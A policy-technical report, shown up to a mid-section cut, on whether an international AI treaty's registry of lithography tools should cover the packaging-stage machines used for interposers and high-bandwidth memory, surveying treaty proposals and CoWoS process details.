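# Should an AI treaty's registry of lithography tools include those used for interposers and high-bandwidth memory?

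## What packaging-stage lithography is, and the question it raises for a tool registry

Lithography is the printing step of chipmaking. A machine projects light through a patterned plate onto a silicon disc coated with a light-sensitive film, and the pattern in the film determines where other machines remove or add material. Chipmakers use this process to form transistors and the wiring above them. They also use much coarser lithography machines for advanced packaging, which joins several finished chips into one device. An AI accelerator, the kind of processor that trains and runs large AI models, needs both kinds of lithography.

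Over the past few years, researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit or halt dangerous AI development by controlling these accelerators, and some would put chipmaking machines under international control as well. The drafts usually focus on the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanner, which prints the smallest features of a processor. A register built around EUV would leave out nearly all the lithography machines used in packaging. How much that omission matters depends on whether those machines are a bottleneck in accelerator production and how easily a government could do without them.

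### From bare wafer to finished package

An accelerator starts as a bare wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A foundry such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors to other firms' designs, coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and loads it into a scanner. The scanner holds a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer. Each exposure prints that pattern onto one rectangle of the wafer, called the reticle field, which on a standard machine measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A wafer has the area of about 82 such fields, but fewer fit because its edge is round. The foundry then develops the resist, etches or deposits material through the openings, and repeats the process for each new layer, dozens of times in all.

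Two measures describe the quality of the printing. Overlay is the error in placing a new layer on top of the one beneath, and it has to stay well below the size of the features or the wires will miss their contacts. Resolution is the smallest feature a machine can print reliably, and it follows a simple rule:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ is a factor that gets smaller as the process pushes the optics harder. With k₁ at 0.3, an EUV scanner (13.5 nanometres, NA 0.33) prints features of about 12 nanometres. At the same k₁, an ArF immersion scanner, which shines 193-nanometre laser light through a film of water at an NA of 1.35, prints features of about 43 nanometres. Most packaging machines use the i-line, the 365-nanometre light of a mercury lamp. With an illustrative NA of 0.2 and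 a relaxed k₁ of 0.6, such a machine prints features of 1.1 micrometres, some ninety times coarser than the EUV scanner's.

The low aperture is deliberate because it increases depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Packaging plants need that depth because they print through thick resist on wafers that warp. Depth of focus scales roughly with λ/NA², and is about 9 micrometres for the illustrative i-line machine, compared with something like a tenth of a micrometre for immersion. A packaging machine is therefore a different tool from a front-end scanner, and the far more expensive immersion scanner would perform worse on many packaging layers.

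"Front-end" here covers everything up to the last layer of wiring on the chip itself. The foundry prints the finest layers with EUV and the next finest with ArF immersion. It uses dry ArF and KrF (248-nanometre) scanners for coarser layers, and i-line scanners for a few of the coarsest. Once the top wiring layer is complete, these scanners are no longer needed for the processor. The wafer now holds dozens of dies, each of which is one chip's worth of silicon before packaging.

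Packaging-stage lithography begins on that same wafer. Each die needs thousands of connections to the outside, so the foundry opens small holes in a fresh, thick layer of resist and plates copper and solder into them, forming pillars called microbumps. The foundry usually patterns the resist with a stepper, which exposes a whole field at once, whereas a scanner sweeps a slit of light across it. Then the foundry saws the wafer into separate dies.

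High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made separately, as a stack of DRAM dies on a base die. The memory maker prints the DRAM with front-end scanners, much as a foundry prints logic. To connect the stack, it makes through-silicon vias (TSVs), copper-filled holes that run vertically through each thinned die, and adds microbumps to join one die to the next.

An interposer is a layer of wiring in silicon or polymer that lies under the processor and memory and connects them side by side. Its copper lines sit in redistribution layers (RDLs), named for moving connections from one position to another. Many interposers are larger than a reticle field, so the plant has to print them in adjoining exposures with wires that cross the seam, a technique called stitching. TSMC sells its interposer packages under the name CoWoS. CoWoS-S has a silicon interposer, CoWoS-R has a polymer one, and CoWoS-L has a polymer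 one with small silicon bridges set into it. The features printed in interposer work range from about 0.4 micrometres to tens of micrometres.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names companies involved in making an NVIDIA product. TSMC may make the compute die, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the HBM, CoWoS packaging joins the parts, and a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai or Wistron assembles the finished system.

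Some front-end lithography tools can also do packaging work. Interposer wiring of 0.4 micrometres is near the limit of an i-line machine but well within the range of a KrF scanner, so a company with spare KrF capacity in an older fab can print it there. This is the main reason the exact scope of a front-end list matters so much for packaging.

### What a registry of lithography tools would record

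*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives the most concrete description of such a registry, intended to show feasibility and explicitly not as a policy suggestion. States would declare their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them to an international organisation, giving their locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers, and would keep the entries current.

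The registry would be of little use unless its entries could be checked. Inspectors at a declared fab would look for machines missing from the list and compare the building with its declared design to find any hidden rooms. They could also monitor what the fab buys and what enters and leaves the site, and fit instruments to the machines to catch under-reported production. To find undeclared fabs, the paper proposes using satellites and other national intelligence, equipment suppliers' sales records, and challenge inspections. Scrapped machines also need monitoring, since a state could report a machine as destroyed and keep it. The paper leaves open which equipment belongs on the list.

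Scanners are attractive entries for a registry because each one can expose only so many wafers an hour and every wafer needs a known number of passes, so the number of scanners limits a site's output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring something similar by inspecting semiconductor plants to determine how many chips they produce.

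EUV has the further advantage of a single supplier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, identifies the Dutch firm ASML as the only provider of the lithography equipment that cutting-edge chips require, and treats this as one of the supply chain's major choke points. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years, unless another way of making chips becomes viable.

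The case for adding immersion scanners depends on that last condition. A fab without EUV can use an immersion scanner to expose a single layer several times and interleave the patterns. This takes longer and lowers yield, but the fab can still produce processors good enough for AI. An EUV-only list would omit the scanners used for this, and export controls already cover some immersion scanners.

A front-end scanner registry could thus be narrow, covering only EUV and ArF immersion scanners, or wide, also covering the other deep-ultraviolet scanners, dry ArF and KrF.

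| Tool class | Wavelength | In the narrow version | In the wide version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner | 13.5 nm | Yes | Yes |
| ArF immersion scanner | 193 nm, through water | Yes | Yes |
| ArF dry scanner | 193 nm | No | Yes |
| KrF scanner | 248 nm | No | Yes |
| i-line stepper or scanner | 365 nm | No | No |
| Direct imaging (writes a digital pattern without a mask) | Varies | No | No |

Under the narrow version, a plant could print an entire interposer, including its fine wiring, without using a listed machine. The wide version would cover any KrF scanner the plant used, leaving only i-line and direct-imaging tools unlisted. Whether a front-end registry misses packaging therefore depends on which version is meant.

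A wide registry would burden older fabs all over the world, which use dry ArF and KrF scanners. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* stresses how much depends on such capacity, including power management, networking, vehicles, industrial equipment, and the supporting chips around the accelerator itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favors a narrower scope for a similar reason. Its proposed chips agreement would apply only to state-of-the-art AI chips and the very advanced equipment used to make them, and would mostly leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone. On that principle, the registry would exclude i-line steppers unless someone shows that they do something special for AI.

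### How far the published proposals reach into packaging

The literature on AI treaties already addresses packaging. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chip production, including HBM fabrication, logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop where monitoring is not feasible. In the accompanying notes, Scher and colleagues suggest starting with HBM, logic dies and the subsequent steps, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines."

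So the draft covers packaging plants and EUV lithography, but Article VI does not mention packaging lithography. It leaves the definitions of production facilities and relevant hardware to an annex that nobody has written yet.

The annex would matter because Article VI has two very different rules for machines. Transfers of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" between treaty members have no presumption of approval and require consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Members can transfer equipment that makes other advanced chips to each other without restriction. An i-line stepper could fall under either rule, or under neither if its products do not count as advanced. If it fell under the first, a packaging company in Malaysia would need the United States and China to agree before it could buy one from Japan. The drafters justify the strict rule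 by arguing that chips are useful for only a few years but manufacturing capacity can produce them for many, and that a state could join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave. That argument applies to packaging equipment only if going without it would actually limit what the departing state could build.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to listing packaging tools. Its register of regulated components has three tiers. Tier 1 includes EUV scanners, design software, inspection tools, and key optics and lasers. Tier 2 covers consumables such as EUV masks and specialty photoresists. The two entries in Tier 3, "Advanced Packaging Equipment," are hybrid bonding machines, which join copper pads directly without solder, and equipment for producing HBM and for implementing packages like CoWoS.

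Read literally, that second entry covers every packaging stepper, along with the plating baths and the saws. But it gives no wavelength, resolution or machine type, so a customs officer could not use it to recognise a listed item at the border. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer the list as a starting point that needs regular updating, so this is no great fault in their paper. Still, the most specific proposal on packaging equipment leaves the lithography question unanswered.

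Elsewhere, the examples come from front-end chipmaking. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives EUV machines as its example of critical equipment and silicon wafers as its example of a critical material. Harack and colleagues would ideally verify hardware "at all high-leverage points in the supply chain", which could include packaging, but their example is semiconductor fabrication.

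*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds export controls on fab equipment in only two, the draft treaty and the tiered register. That count is slightly low, because Scher and Thiergart's report, another of the eight, says that securing the supply chain will likely involve multilateral export controls on chip production equipment. Still, most of the proposals seem to focus more on tracking chips than on chipmaking equipment.

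There is a decent argument for that order. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that tracking every new accelerator from fabrication through packaging to its data centre is feasible today because so few companies are involved. TSMC dominates CoWoS, three firms make HBM, and ASML alone makes EUV machines. They also think covert fabs cannot yet produce frontier chips. If inspectors are already in every packaging plant that matters, a list of the steppers inside adds little. The list would be useful for revealing an undeclared plant, and Koopmanschap and Barten do expect equipment tracking to become more useful as violations require less computing and smaller hidden fabs become practical.

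Their case rests on the concentration of packaging, which doesn't establish that the supply of packaging tools is concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent and gives the step a concentration index of 8,100, which is 90 squared. These figures measure who does the packaging, not who makes the steppers, how many of them TSMC needs, or whether a rival could order the same ones. A company can dominate an industry with machines that anyone can buy if its advantage is yield, experience or its customers' trust. So packaging capacity may well be scarce even when the lithography tools it requires are plentiful.

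### When a tool class is a distinct bottleneck

Scher and Thiergart recommend basing a supply-chain registry on a thorough assessment of current bottlenecks and crucial actors, and they rate such a registry as highly feasible within a year. Applying that advice to a class of machines requires a definition of a bottleneck strict enough to exclude some tools. Under a usable definition, a tool is a distinct bottleneck if it is necessary, limits output, is hard to replace, and is not already visible through the front-end scanner registry.

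Necessity is the easiest condition to check, and it already rules out some tools on the published lists. Al Ramiah and colleagues put hybrid bonders in Tier 3 of their register, but an accelerator whose dies and memory stacks connect entirely through microbumps can be made without them. Future designs could require hybrid bonders, and the register would then have to be updated.

A tool can be necessary for making accelerators without limiting how many are made. Plants must saw every wafer into dies, but if a plant's saws are idle for part of the day, adding a saw will not increase accelerator output, and removing one may not reduce it. The step that matters for a treaty is the one that reaches capacity first. Evidence that a tool is busy, or that its maker's sales are rising, is not enough to show that the tool limits output.

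Mask aligners are too easy to replace to be worth registering on their own. These simple machines print a whole wafer at once through a mask held close to its surface, and some plants use them for bumps tens of micrometres wide. Steppers and direct imaging machines can print the same bumps, so if the registry covered only aligners, buyers would mostly switch to those.

Some tools meet every other criterion for the registry but fail on visibility. One is the coater-developer, which stands next to each EUV or immersion scanner, applies the resist and develops it after exposure. It is indispensable, it can hold up production, and one company, Tokyo Electron, supplies most of the market. But there is roughly one coater-developer per scanner, so an inspector who knows where the scanners are can find the coater-developers too, and would learn very little from a separate register.

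Packaging lithography almost certainly meets the necessity condition if the class includes every way of patterning a package, since nobody makes microbumps or interposer wiring without patterning. Whether it meets the other three conditions is open and depends on how broadly the class is defined. Packaging lithography as a whole is hard to replace almost by definition, but i-line steppers might not be if direct imaging can take over their layers. A registry limited to i-line steppers would also miss the KrF scanners that print interposers, which a registry of all packaging lithography would include.

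Sales of a machine can help reveal a hidden factory even if the machine is not a bottleneck today, so one could object that the test is too strict. An intelligence service would be interested in an unexplained order for twenty steppers, for example, whether or not steppers are scarce. That is a fair reason to watch sales, but a weaker reason to require every owner in the world to declare every machine, as a registry does. The more common the machine, the more innocent orders there are to explain.

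The test could also mislead if applied to the wrong actor. Scher and Thiergart assume a violator with the resources of a major state, prepared to spend billions of dollars, and they warn against confusing what companies do to save money with the only thing a government could do. By that standard, a packaging lithography tool is hard to replace only if such a government would struggle to replace it. TSMC may have excellent commercial reasons to prefer one kind of stepper. A substitute that ran at a third of the speed and spoiled a fifth of the interposers would ruin its margins, but a government trying to build accelerators in secret might accept it.

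## Which layers of an interposer are printed, and with what precision

How hard a packaging tool is to replace depends on what it prints, and feature sizes vary widely between the layers of an interposer. The finest copper lines on a silicon interposer are about 0.4 micrometres wide. The solder bumps on its underside are well over a hundred times wider, and a plant could print them with almost any lithography machine of the past forty years. Only the fine wiring needs a machine comparable to a front-end scanner, so the treaty's drafters need to know which layers contain that wiring and which machines print it.

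### The silicon interposer, step by step

The interposer in a CoWoS-S package starts as a blank 300-millimetre wafer, and no transistors are built on it. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* gives the order of the manufacturing steps. *Redistribution Layers (RDLs) for 2.5D/3D IC Integration*, by Lau, Tzeng and colleagues, gives most of the dimensions of a similar interposer that they built in Taiwan in 2013. It reports metal thicknesses but not resist thicknesses, so the resist thicknesses below are rough estimates based on what the process requires. Where the plant etches through openings in the resist, the resist has to outlast the etch. Where it plates metal into the openings, the resist has to be at least about as thick as the metal.

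The foundry begins by etching holes partway through the wafer for the through-silicon vias. Lau and colleagues made theirs about 10 micrometres wide and 105 micrometres deep. They etched the holes through patterned resist, lined them with oxide and thin metal films, filled them with copper and polished off the excess. Resist a few micrometres thick will survive this etch, and a packaging stepper or even a mask aligner can print a 10-micrometre opening.

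Some interposers also contain capacitors that steady the power supply. The foundry builds them in deep, narrow trenches in the same silicon. It can etch the trenches before or after the vias, according to WikiChip. The capacitors add at least one printed layer, and the trenches are probably narrow enough to need the same scanner as the wiring.

The foundry makes the fine copper wiring next, using a method called damascene. It deposits a layer of oxide, prints and etches a pattern into it, fills the pattern with copper and polishes the surface flat. Each wiring layer needs one exposure for the vertical connections and another for the lines. The copper is only one or two micrometres thick, so a resist about a micrometre thick is enough. Lau and colleagues used a mask aligner, and their narrowest lines were 3 micrometres wide. Even at that width, particles on the mask sometimes punched holes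 in the resist and caused short circuits between layers. TSMC's lines are several times narrower, too narrow for an aligner to print.

Above the wiring, the foundry prints openings for the contact pads and then the pattern for the microbumps. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, a 2023 TSMC paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues, gives the spacing of microbumps as 30 to 60 micrometres from centre to centre. The resist has to be a few tens of micrometres thick. I-line steppers do this work routinely.

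Workers then attach the processor and memory, fill the gaps with resin and mould more resin around the chips. They turn the assembly over and grind the interposer down to about 100 micrometres to reach the buried ends of the vias. Lau and colleagues instead glued the interposer to a carrier wafer and thinned it before attaching any chips. In both versions, the last printing takes place on the back of the thinned interposer. The plant can add wiring there, though NVIDIA's A100 has none on that side. It then prints and plates the C4 bumps, the larger solder bumps that connect the interposer to the package substrate. These are typically spaced 100 micrometres or more apart, and the resist is perhaps 50 to 100 micrometres thick. A stepper, an aligner or a direct imaging machine can print them.

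Lau and colleagues' flow takes about ten exposures for an interposer with three wiring layers: one for the vias, six for the wiring, two for the pads and one for the back-side bumps. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports Samsung's estimate that the coming HBM4E memory could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E, and Samsung proposes eight. In Lau and colleagues' flow, eight layers would take sixteen wiring exposures out of about twenty.

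### Which wavelength prints the fine wiring

The wide registry covers the machines that print this wiring only if they use KrF or ArF light rather than i-line. Hu and colleagues don't give the wavelength, and neither do Hou, Lee and colleagues in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, also from TSMC in 2023.

TSMC probably prints its interposers with a front-end scanner, though the evidence is indirect. Hu and colleagues write that TSMC makes the interposer "in a wafer fab environment", and they measure interposers in units of a 25.52 by 32.52 millimetre field, which is the usable part of the standard front-end field. The field size doesn't identify the type of scanner, because i-line, KrF and ArF scanners all share it. Chip Scale Review (2022) traces silicon-interposer wiring to the back end of a 65-nanometre chip process, but fabs of that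 generation have KrF and dry ArF scanners as well as i-line ones.

Optics narrows the choice further. By the resolution rule, k₁ = line width × NA / λ. For evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and values under about 0.35 are difficult to achieve. The numerical apertures in this table are illustrative, except for that of the XT:260, an i-line scanner that ASML sells for packaging and other uses.

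| Machine | NA | k₁ for 0.4 µm lines | k₁ for 0.2 µm lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging i-line stepper | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ASML XT:260 (i-line) | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Front-end i-line scanner | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| KrF scanner | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.48 |

The table includes a column for 0.2 micrometres because the published dimensions conflict. The line width usually given for silicon interposers is 0.4 micrometres. But Lau and colleagues give 0.4 micrometres as the pitch of an early TSMC interposer for the chip company Xilinx, and pitch includes both the line and the gap beside it. If that is correct, the lines are 0.2 micrometres wide, and KrF would be the natural choice. The 0.4 figure may instead be a line width mislabelled as a pitch.

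The tool is therefore most likely a KrF scanner, though at 0.4 micrometres a front-end i-line scanner is also possible. Dry ArF would work too, but it would cost more and bring little benefit. This is an inference from dimensions, which a treaty body could check by asking TSMC or inspecting one production line.

ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260* page gives a resolution of 400 nanometres with options, and *ASML takes a first step in back-end semicon* (Raaijmakers, 2025) reports that the machine is mainly for interposers. If TSMC moved its fine wiring from KrF scanners to the XT:260, the wide registry would no longer cover the machines that print that wiring, even though the interposer had not changed.

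### Polymer interposers and silicon bridges

The CoWoS-R interposer contains no silicon, so there are no through-silicon vias to etch. The plant spreads a polymer over a carrier, prints holes in it for the vertical connections, and coats the surface with a thin metal film. It then prints the wiring pattern in a layer of resist, plates copper into the openings, and removes the resist and the metal film beneath it. Each wiring layer again takes two exposures. The polymer process that Lau and colleagues describe produces copper 3 to 4 micrometres thick, so the resist has to be about 5 micrometres thick or a little more.

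TSMC's *CoWoS* page puts the minimum line width and gap at 2 micrometres each, which many machines can print. *A critical review of lithography methodologies*, a 2023 survey, finds that aligners, steppers, direct laser writing and laser ablation can print lines between 0.8 and 1.5 micrometres wide. Tom's Hardware's *LG enters chip packaging arena with Laser Direct Imaging machine* describes a direct imaging machine with a 405-nanometre laser that prints 1.5-micrometre lines, fine enough for CoWoS-R but too coarse for CoWoS-S. A plant could therefore make an entire polymer interposer without a machine listed in either version of the registry.

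The drawback of a polymer interposer is its lower wiring density. Lines with a 4-micrometre pitch give 250 wires per millimetre in each layer, against 1,250 at a pitch of 0.8 micrometres. Memory needs thousands of connections, so a polymer interposer needs more layers or a narrower link. It can also warp. SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* reports that AMD originally designed its MI300 accelerator for CoWoS-R. SemiAnalysis believes AMD switched to silicon because of warpage and thermal stability.

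High-end accelerators may not always need fine wiring. Ahmad and colleagues describe a design by the chip company Marvell that carries 4.1 terabytes per second between a processor and a custom memory stack, matching a standard HBM4E connection, over nine routing layers with 2-micrometre lines. The design moves part of the processor's memory interface into the stack's base die, which shortens the wires from 6.5 millimetres to 1.5. Marvell presented an analysis of the routing and signals, not a product in volume production, and the custom base die requires an advanced logic process. Still, a government that could make such a base die might be able to avoid fine interposer lithography altogether, in which case the scanners that matter would again be the front-end ones.

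CoWoS-L confines the fine wiring to small pieces of silicon called bridges. In the process Hu and colleagues describe, TSMC forms tall copper posts, called through-insulator vias, on a carrier wafer and places the finished bridges between them. It fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface, and prints a redistribution layer on top. After attaching the processor and memory, it prints another redistribution layer on the back and then the C4 bumps. In the larger structure that Hou and colleagues tested, the posts are 50 micrometres wide and the six back-side layers have lines 11 micrometres wide. None of these layers needs a front-end scanner.

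The bridges are made in a separate process that resembles a miniature CoWoS-S. It forms vias through the silicon, then a first copper layer, then finer wiring. Hu and colleagues made one version in oxide with lines and gaps of 0.8 micrometres, and another in polymer at 2 micrometres. I-line packaging machines could print either, since Canon's *FPA-5520iV / HR Option* page gives a resolution of 0.8 micrometres. But TSMC now says that the wiring in its bridges matches the wiring it offers in CoWoS-S, so production bridges may have finer wiring than those of 2023, and KrF scanners may well print it.

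Bridges also reduce the amount of fine printing. Intel, which embeds bridges in the package substrate, is testing one that measures 3 by 18 millimetres, according to Ahmad and colleagues. About fifteen of that size fit in one reticle field. Intel's newest bridges have ten metal layers, up from four in the earlier kind that Chip Scale Review describes, so each one takes more exposures. Their total area is still far smaller than that of a full silicon interposer.

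### Stitching, and why the size of the field matters

When a foundry stitches a large silicon interposer together from several fields, it may use a different mask for each. The difficulty is aligning the lines where two fields meet. A placement error of 0.1 micrometres hardly affects a line 2 micrometres wide, but it shifts a 0.4-micrometre line by a quarter of its width.

Hu and colleagues report that stitching with up to four masks enlarged CoWoS-S interposers to about 2,500 square millimetres, or three fields. They expected four fields or more to be extremely challenging. Extra masks slow production, errors at the seams are harder to control, and the chance of a defect rises with the area of each interposer. Thin silicon can also crack. TSMC now offers CoWoS-S up to 3.3 fields and recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R for larger sizes. It has mass-produced CoWoS-L at 3.5 fields since 2024.

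SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese packaging company, says that it also makes stitched interposers, as TSMC does. In its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026), the company claims volume production of silicon interposers up to about three fields in size, with several masks joined per layer. It also says it has developed a process for a six-field package with silicon bridges, but it has not announced volume production.

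In 2024, TSMC planned much larger interposers, of 5.5 fields in 2026 and 8 in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips*. TSMC has since added packages of 14 fields and more, with up to 24 memory stacks by 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). *Chips getting bigger and bigger*, from the newsletter chippub, puts volume production at 14 fields in 2028. It also explains that the number of fields describes the area of the whole assembly, and that no mask is fourteen times larger than usual.

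Masks come in a standard size, so a scanner's magnification determines how much of the wafer one exposure can cover. A front-end scanner shrinks the pattern fourfold, so a patterned area of 104 by 132 millimetres on the mask becomes 26 by 33 on the wafer. The XT:260 shrinks it only twofold, so the same mask covers 52 by 66 millimetres (3,432 square millimetres), four times the area. A Canon stepper covers about the same area, and Clarke reports in *Canon fields lithography stepper for 3D packaging* that a four-shot mode extends it to 100 by 100 millimetres. The table gives the minimum number of exposures per layer needed to cover each interposer, based on area alone.

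| Interposer | Area | Standard field | 52 × 66 mm field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 fields (largest CoWoS-S) | about 2,700 mm² | 4 | 1 |
| 5.5 fields (planned for 2026) | 4,719 mm² | 6 | 2 |
| 8 fields (planned for 2027) | 6,864 mm² | 8 | 2 |
| 14 fields (planned for 2028) | about 12,000 mm² | 14 | 4 |

The larger field needs a quarter as many exposures, but this doesn't make the machine four times as fast, because thick resist needs a lot of light and the lamp has to deliver the same dose to every square millimetre however the wafer is divided. The larger field saves time moving between exposures and changing masks. It also removes seams, and can remove all of them from an interposer the size of 3.3 standard fields. Its drawback is that mask errors shrink only by half, so the mask has to be more accurate.

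Packaging steppers can also stitch exposure fields together. *Fine Pitch Line/Space Lithography for Large Area Package with Multi-Field Stitching* (Ho, Yen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates 1-micrometre lines across several fields of a back-end stepper. So a plant making polymer interposers or the coarse layers of CoWoS-L does not need a front-end scanner just because its package is large.

### Thick resist, warped wafers and alignment through silicon

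Most of these layers need depth of focus more than resolution, and increasing one reduces the other. 3D InCites' *Lithography Challenges 2.5D Interposer Manufacturing* (2014) recommended a numerical aperture (NA) of only 0.1 to 0.15 for interposer work and said submicron resolution would not be needed in the foreseeable future. Depth of focus is roughly λ/NA², where λ is the wavelength of the light, so an i-line machine with that aperture has a depth of focus of 16 to 36 micrometres. The XT:260, with an adjustable aperture of 0.25 to 0.35, has about 3 to 6 micrometres. A KrF scanner at 0.6 has about 0.7, which is enough for fine wiring on a flat wafer but far too little for a clean opening through 30 micrometres of resist.

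The forecast about resolution was wrong, but 0.4-micrometre wiring and tall bumps still need very different optical settings, and a foundry that prints both will usually need different machines for them. Spare KrF capacity helps with the wiring but does little for the bumps.

Warpage uses up more of the available depth of focus. Silicon, copper and moulding compound expand by different amounts when heated, so a wafer that combines them bends as it cools. Hou and colleagues measured warpage of about 65 micrometres at room temperature and 150 at 240 degrees Celsius in a finished package 91 millimetres across. In a lithography machine, a vacuum chuck pulls the wafer flat and the machine refocuses as it moves across the surface, but any unevenness that remains within a field has to fit within the depth of focus, along with the resist. The stack may also be too thick for an ordinary machine. ASML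 built the XT:260 to accept wafers up to 1.7 millimetres thick, more than twice the usual 775 micrometres.

Alignment is a separate problem. When a plant turns the interposer over to print on its back, the marks from earlier layers are on the far side of the silicon. Infrared light passes through silicon, so an infrared sensor can find them, and ASML added one to the XT:260 that aligns on through-silicon vias. In moulded packages, the chips or bridges also move slightly as the resin hardens, and a mask can't follow each one because its pattern is fixed. EV Group, which sells maskless machines, gives this as a reason to use a digital pattern, since software can redraw the wiring to meet chips that have shifted.

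### From round wafers to rectangular panels

Very large interposers can leave about half of a round wafer unused. A 300-millimetre wafer has almost six times the area of a 14-field interposer, but only three fit if they are square. A panel 600 millimetres on each side would hold 25. Reducing this waste is the main attraction of panel-level packaging, which builds the interposer layers on a large rectangle of glass or organic material.

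The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns samples and equipment orders, not volume production of AI interposers on panels. Ahmad and colleagues saw an Intel test package 240 millimetres square, the size of about 67 reticle fields, and noted severe warpage in the sample on display. LG's production institute contracted to supply an unnamed packaging company with its direct imaging machine, which accepts substrates up to 600 by 600 millimetres. SEMI's *Large-Field Lithography* (2026), an account of an industry session, treats depth of focus and alignment as equal in importance to resolution on panels, and lists the adoption of panel-format lithography as a development still to watch.

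Manufacturers have long made the organic substrates under chips on panels, and Intel embeds its bridges in such substrates. If they began making the interposer's redistribution layers on panels too, neither version of the registry would cover the machines that print those layers, because a front-end wafer scanner cannot hold a 600-millimetre panel. Silicon bridges would still be made on round wafers, and the wide version would still cover any KrF scanner that printed them.

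### What each version of the registry would cover

The table lists machines that a plant would normally choose. An immersion scanner could also print the fine wiring, but a foundry has little reason to use scanner time on it.

| Printed layer | Feature size | Tools that can print it | Covered by narrow version | Covered by wide version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through-silicon vias | about 10 µm wide | i-line stepper, mask aligner | No | No |
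| Deep-trench capacitors | probably about 1 µm or less | KrF or i-line scanner | No | KrF only |
| Fine wiring, silicon interposer | about 0.4 µm lines | KrF scanner, high-aperture i-line scanner | No | KrF only |
| Fine wiring, silicon bridge | 0.8 µm lines, possibly finer | KrF scanner, finest i-line packaging tools | No | KrF only |
| Polymer interposer wiring | 2 µm lines | i-line stepper, direct imaging | No | No |
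| Microbumps | 20–60 µm pitch | i-line stepper | No | No |
| Through-insulator vias | 50 µm wide | i-line stepper, aligner, direct imaging | No | No |
| Back-side wiring, large CoWoS-L | 11 µm lines | i-line stepper, direct imaging | No | No |
| C4 bumps | 100 µm pitch or more | i-line stepper, aligner, direct imaging | No | No |
| Redistribution layers on panels | 1.5 µm lines and wider | Panel stepper, direct imaging | No | No |

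A registry that sorts lithography machines by the type of plant they are in could easily miss some used for interposers. TSMC makes its silicon interposers in a fab, and Raaijmakers (2025), in *ASML's XT260 i-line scanner set to become most advanced litho system*, places interposer exposure "at the end of the front-end", so a rule covering only packaging plants would miss the fine wiring printed there. A rule covering only foundries could miss interposer work at packaging companies. SemiAnalysis reported that packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor had to buy silicon interposers from a foundry, but SJ Semiconductor, also a packaging company, lists the processing and stitching of large silicon interposers among its own techniques.

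Process names are also a risky way to define what the registry covers. SemiAnalysis considers the common name "65-nanometre interposer" inaccurate for the silicon part, because the part has no transistors and its wiring only loosely resembles that of a 65-nanometre chip. A rule that applied to logic production below a given node would not clearly cover it.

A numerical threshold has to specify line width or pitch, since suppliers quote both. An interposer with 0.4-micrometre lines has a pitch of 0.8 micrometres, so a limit of 0.5 micrometres would cover it if the limit applied to line width but not if it applied to pitch. The threshold would also have to specify which configuration of the machine counts. ASML's figure of 400 nanometres and Canon's of 0.8 micrometres both depend on options, so a limit could cover one machine and exclude another with the same model name.

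Most packaging machines are steppers, but the XT:260 is a scanner. A registry that listed only "i-line packaging steppers" would omit it, even though it is the packaging tool best able to replace KrF tools for printing fine wiring.

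## Which steps in high-bandwidth memory need packaging tools

The memory stacks beside the processor also go through packaging-stage lithography, but much less of it than the interposer does. A DRAM wafer for HBM passes through front-end scanners dozens of times but needs as few as three packaging-stage exposures, none of which has to print features finer than a few micrometres. The hardest parts of making HBM mostly come between those exposures, when the manufacturer etches and fills the vias, grinds the wafers thin and bonds a dozen dies into a stack.

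### From DRAM wafer to finished stack

The memory maker first prints transistors and memory cells with front-end scanners, as it does for any DRAM. It then interrupts this work to make the through-silicon vias. SK hynix, the Korean company that leads the HBM market, uses an order called via-middle. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For Through-Silicon Vias* defines via-first as making the vias before the transistors, via-middle as making them after the transistors but before the wiring, and via-last as making them after some or all of the wiring.

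To make the vias, SK hynix deposits a hard mask, a film that survives a long etch better than photoresist. It patterns the mask through resist and etches deep holes into the silicon, then lines, fills and polishes them much as a foundry does for a silicon interposer. The wafer then goes back to the front-end scanners, which pattern its wiring. At this point the lower ends of the vias are still buried in the silicon.

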